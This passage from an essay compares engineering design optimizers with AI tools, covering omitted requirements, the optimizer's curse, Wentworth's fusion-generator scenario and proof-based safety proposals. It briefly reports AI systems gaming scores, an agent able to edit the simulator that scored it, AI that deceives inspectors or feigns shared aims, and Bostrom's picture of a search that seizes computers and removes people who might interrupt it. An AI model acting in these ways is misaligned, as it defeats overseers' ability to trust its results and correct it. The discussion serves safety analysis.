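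A summary can do this without any intent to mislead. The program that optimized the aluminium tube for column buckling alone would report a strength of 73 kN without flagging the paper-thin wall. A longer explanation would omit the same problem, because wall buckling was not in the program's equations.

Even Google Maps can have this problem because, as Gwern points out, drivers who follow its advice change the traffic. Suppose a main road always takes 30 minutes, while a side street takes 20 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 50 cars. If the software assumes the side street is empty and sends 1,000 drivers down it, each takes 40 minutes. The predicted saving of 10 minutes becomes a loss of 10, a retained share of −1. This happens even though the software only gives advice that drivers can refuse, because its model omits the effect of that advice on traffic.

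### Search inside the tool

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers software that searches for a solution that meets a formal definition of success. He sees two ways this could go wrong. The search might return a solution that meets the definition but differs radically from what the programmer wanted. It might also become sophisticated enough to plan its own work. In the passage Gwern quotes, such a plan begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating people who might interrupt.

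Design software provides plenty of evidence for the first problem, that optimizers find unintended solutions. Designs with floating solar panels and designs that let neutrons leak past a beamstop both satisfied a formal score, and How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* notes that Bostrom alludes to the evolved circuit that turned into a radio. These cases show that even weak searches often find unintended solutions, but not that those solutions are catastrophic. That depends on what people build and how much harm it can do before anyone notices.

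There is no comparable evidence for the second problem. A topology optimizer repeats a fixed loop and cannot order more computers, but searches run by language models can take a wider range of actions. Antigravity could edit the simulator that scored its designs, whereas the CAD agents studied by Berger and colleagues could read the structural analysis but not change it. Denying a search access to its own evaluator takes little effort and removes the most direct way for it to inflate its scores, but does not fix errors already in the evaluator.

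Bengio and colleagues accept that non-agentic AI could still have these problems. They warn that asking it for plans of action could bring back the risks of goal-seeking, and that if a goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the AI might exploit loopholes in them. A request for the lightest bracket that passes a stress check is a mild example of such a goal. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that people could misuse the system by asking how to build a weapon, or turn it into an agent by repeatedly feeding back the results of its advice.

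### The fusion generator

The failures above all involve a design that falls short of its prediction or of what the user wanted, but John Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020) describes harm from a design that works perfectly. An inventor asks a future language model for a cheap fusion generator that a hobbyist could build in a garage. The inventor publishes the plans and the world gets clean power, but the inventor never asked whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have answered yes, but nothing in the request prompted it to include this. Eventually other people work out how to do it, and anyone with a garage can make a nuclear weapon.

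Wentworth concludes that a tool is safe only if its user is, and that users cannot be relied on to ask the right questions about systems too complicated for them to understand. Powerful AI would be most valuable for those same systems. No one can take back the plans after publishing them.

In the terms used for brackets and crystals, the bomb is a case of an omitted requirement. The retained share would be one, because the generator delivers all the power that the model predicted and the definition of performance doesn't include the harm from the bomb.

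Some requirements are also harder to write down than others. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), on Drexler's book, describes a worry that AI services will be better at objective goals, such as maximizing a company's profit, than at vague ones, such as making it behave responsibly. Design software has the same bias because it can easily score mass and stiffness but not "no serious harm to other people."

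### Replies to the scenario

One commenter replies that nothing is inherently safe, giving the example that a knife is a tool but nobody gives one to a baby. The commenter takes the usual argument for tools to be only that a tool does not optimize against its user, so one class of danger is absent. The engineering record is consistent with this, since the optimizers in the earlier sections found errors in their models but none worked to stop people from discovering them.

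Wentworth answers with a story about a bomber that had identical, side-by-side levers for the flaps and the landing gear. Pilots kept pulling the wrong one until someone attached a small rubber wheel to the landing-gear lever. Blaming the pilots would have missed the design fault. A designer can build in a safeguard once, so that safety doesn't depend on users avoiding the mistake every time.

Suppose each risky use of a tool has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. At 100 such uses a year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 percent after ten years and approaches certainty after that. The commenter responds that people learn. Accident rates have fallen over the last few centuries as people came to understand dangerous technologies and built tools for checking their work, such as the debuggers programmers use. If the number of risky uses starts at 100 a year and falls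 by a fifth each year, the total over all time is 500, and the chance of a disaster levels off at about 39 percent.

Which picture applies depends largely on whether people can learn from failures that do little harm. Engineers learned about shell buckling by crushing hundreds of cylinders, and reviewers now check for it routinely. A standard question about dangerous uses would have caught the fusion problem, if the inventor had trusted the answer and acted on it. But reviews based on past accidents offer little protection against a first accident that is irreversible.

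Other commenters say the story is about misuse, not about AI failing to do what people want, because the generator did what the inventor asked. On this view, the remedy would be to restrict access to the model. Another commenter replies that this is not enough, because a well-meaning member of a small, trusted group could make the same mistake. Another objection is that building a bomb takes more than plans, and the materials and electricity needed might attract attention. This applies to today's nuclear technology, but the scenario assumes a device that people can build at home.

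An experiment with a real design tool came close to the misuse that these commenters describe. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues took a molecule generator that normally penalized predicted toxicity and rewarded it instead. In less than six hours, the generator produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of the molecules, and many of the unfamiliar ones might have proved less toxic in the laboratory, since a search for high predicted toxicity also favors molecules whose toxicity the model overestimates. The experiment still shows that a model designers use to avoid a harm can also be used to seek it.

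### Proofs relative to a world model

Instead of relying on users to ask the right questions, engineers could demand a proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues describe this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

1. a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
2. a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
3. a verifier, which produces a proof, or a weaker quantitative guarantee, that the outputs meet the specification in the world model.

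The AI that proposes a plan can be opaque, because people only have to trust the three parts that check it.

One objection is that a proof covers only what the world model contains. If the model assumes perfect walls, a verifier could prove that the 82.7 mm aluminium tube carries 22 kN. The proof would be valid for that model, but the real tube might fail at 9 kN. A proof can rule out solver error only if the world model contains the original equations rather than the computer's approximation of them. If the model were the coarse finite-element mesh, a checkerboard would pass with a valid proof of its stiffness. The fusion generator would also pass unless the specification mentioned weapons.

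Dalrymple and colleagues recognize that the guarantee depends on the world model, and want the model to represent uncertainty explicitly. It can include a range of possible worlds, and the proof must hold in all of them. For the tube, the range might include every wall flaw up to a certain size. This has an advantage over a model that is accurate on average. If reality lies within the range for every design the search can reach, searching harder does no damage, because there is no undetected weakness to select for. If the range doesn't cover some kinds of design, the search may pick one of those.

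The drawback of such a range is that it makes predictions more cautious. NASA's allowance for flawed walls works somewhat like one, and using it reduced the tube's best predicted strength from 22.2 to 15.3 kN. The allowance still doesn't protect completely, because some test results fall below it.

Bengio and colleagues propose a less absolute version, in which the AI estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. The threshold is stricter when the estimate is uncertain. Suppose a strut has to carry 15 kN, and the system gives an 80 percent probability to the theory that the tube's walls behave perfectly and 20 percent to the theory that they follow NASA's allowance. The 82.7 mm tube has the higher expected strength, 19.6 kN, but a 20 percent chance of failing. The 68.6 mm tube carries 15.3 kN under both theories. A search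 for the highest expected strength selects the 82.7 mm tube, while a rule that limits the chance of failure to 5 percent selects the 68.6 mm tube.

This works only if the theory of flawed walls is on the list. Bengio and colleagues say no system can consider every possible theory, and suggest starting with all the theories scientists have already proposed. That list would have included buckling, though not undiscovered physics.

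### Where the engineering comparison may fail

Design software and more powerful AI are most alike in how their errors arise. In both cases, a search selects options by an incomplete score and tends to pick those whose scores are too high. The mathematics of this effect, known as the optimizer's curse, is the same whether the options are brackets or economic policies.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to catching errors. Most of the failures in this report were visible, repeatable and fairly cheap. A concrete beam cracked in a testing machine, and anyone who doubted the result could cast and test another. A plan for reorganizing a country's food supply can't be tested this way, because there is only one country and the results might take years to appear. Engineering's good record of catching errors may therefore be due more to testing machines than to human judgement.

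Some engineering failures were also slow and hard to see. General Motors wanted a refrigerant that was neither toxic nor flammable, and in 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues there developed one. It was a chlorofluorocarbon, a type of chemical that was later used in spray cans and air conditioners too. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned only in 1974 that such gases could destroy the ozone layer. Each refrigerator worked as designed, so testing more refrigerators would not have revealed the harm. This is the closest real parallel to the fusion generator, although people agreed to phase out the chemicals before the damage became catastrophic.

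A bracket also bends the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but a product that contains software can behave differently during a test. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen did this deliberately, but a search that adjusted an engine's software and scored it only on the standard test could produce something similar by accident.

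The concern is greater when the AI itself is being inspected. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems deceived people or pretended to share their developers' aims. If a design AI did this, a good record on test problems would be weak evidence of how it would behave on real ones, and engineers have no standard allowance for such deception. Bengio and colleagues propose giving the system no memory between questions, so that the same question always gets the same answer. They also propose asking it for predictions as if nobody would see the answer, so that it gains nothing by influencing people. Removing memory would restore some of the repeatability that engineers rely on, but it hasn't been tested as a way to prevent deception in a very capable system.

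### Would a more capable AI find the omissions?

A more capable AI could improve the search for designs and the checks on them equally, or improve one more than the other. Suppose a search can exploit a fifth of the gaps in a physics model and the checks catch half of those, so a tenth of the gaps lead to bad designs. If a stronger search can exploit four fifths of the gaps, the checks have to catch seven out of eight to keep the result at a tenth. If they improve only enough to catch three quarters, a fifth of the gaps will lead to bad designs, twice as many as before.

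Checks will probably improve. Nearly all of the missing physics in the earlier sections was in the literature before the search began, but not in the evaluator. Koiter had explained imperfection sensitivity by 1945, and chemists had made some of the A-Lab's disordered oxides decades before the robots did. A system trained on most of the engineering and chemistry literature could compare a design's assumptions with it far faster than a review committee could. Antigravity, for example, found errors in published solar code and proposed the rule against floating panels.

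But it proposed that rule after the search had produced floating panels, and recognizing an exploit is easier than predicting one. Checks can also do worse on the designs that matter most. The disorder classifier did well on its test crystals but missed nearly a third of the A-Lab products with known disordered versions. And if the same model proposes and checks designs, it may miss the same problems both times. Engineers address this by using a check with different sources of error, such as a conservation law, a separately written solver or a physical test.

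A model may also know about a problem without reporting it. In the fusion scenario, the model already knows about the bomb, so making it more capable would not help unless its designers also made it volunteer such information. One commenter on Wentworth's scenario suggests that an AI should help only when it believes the user understands the consequences of the request. This rule would have protected the inventor but could not have protected Midgley, because in 1928 nobody knew how chlorine destroys ozone. An AI could have prevented that harm only by discovering the chemistry, or by advising people to release the gas slowly and watch the atmosphere for effects it could not predict.
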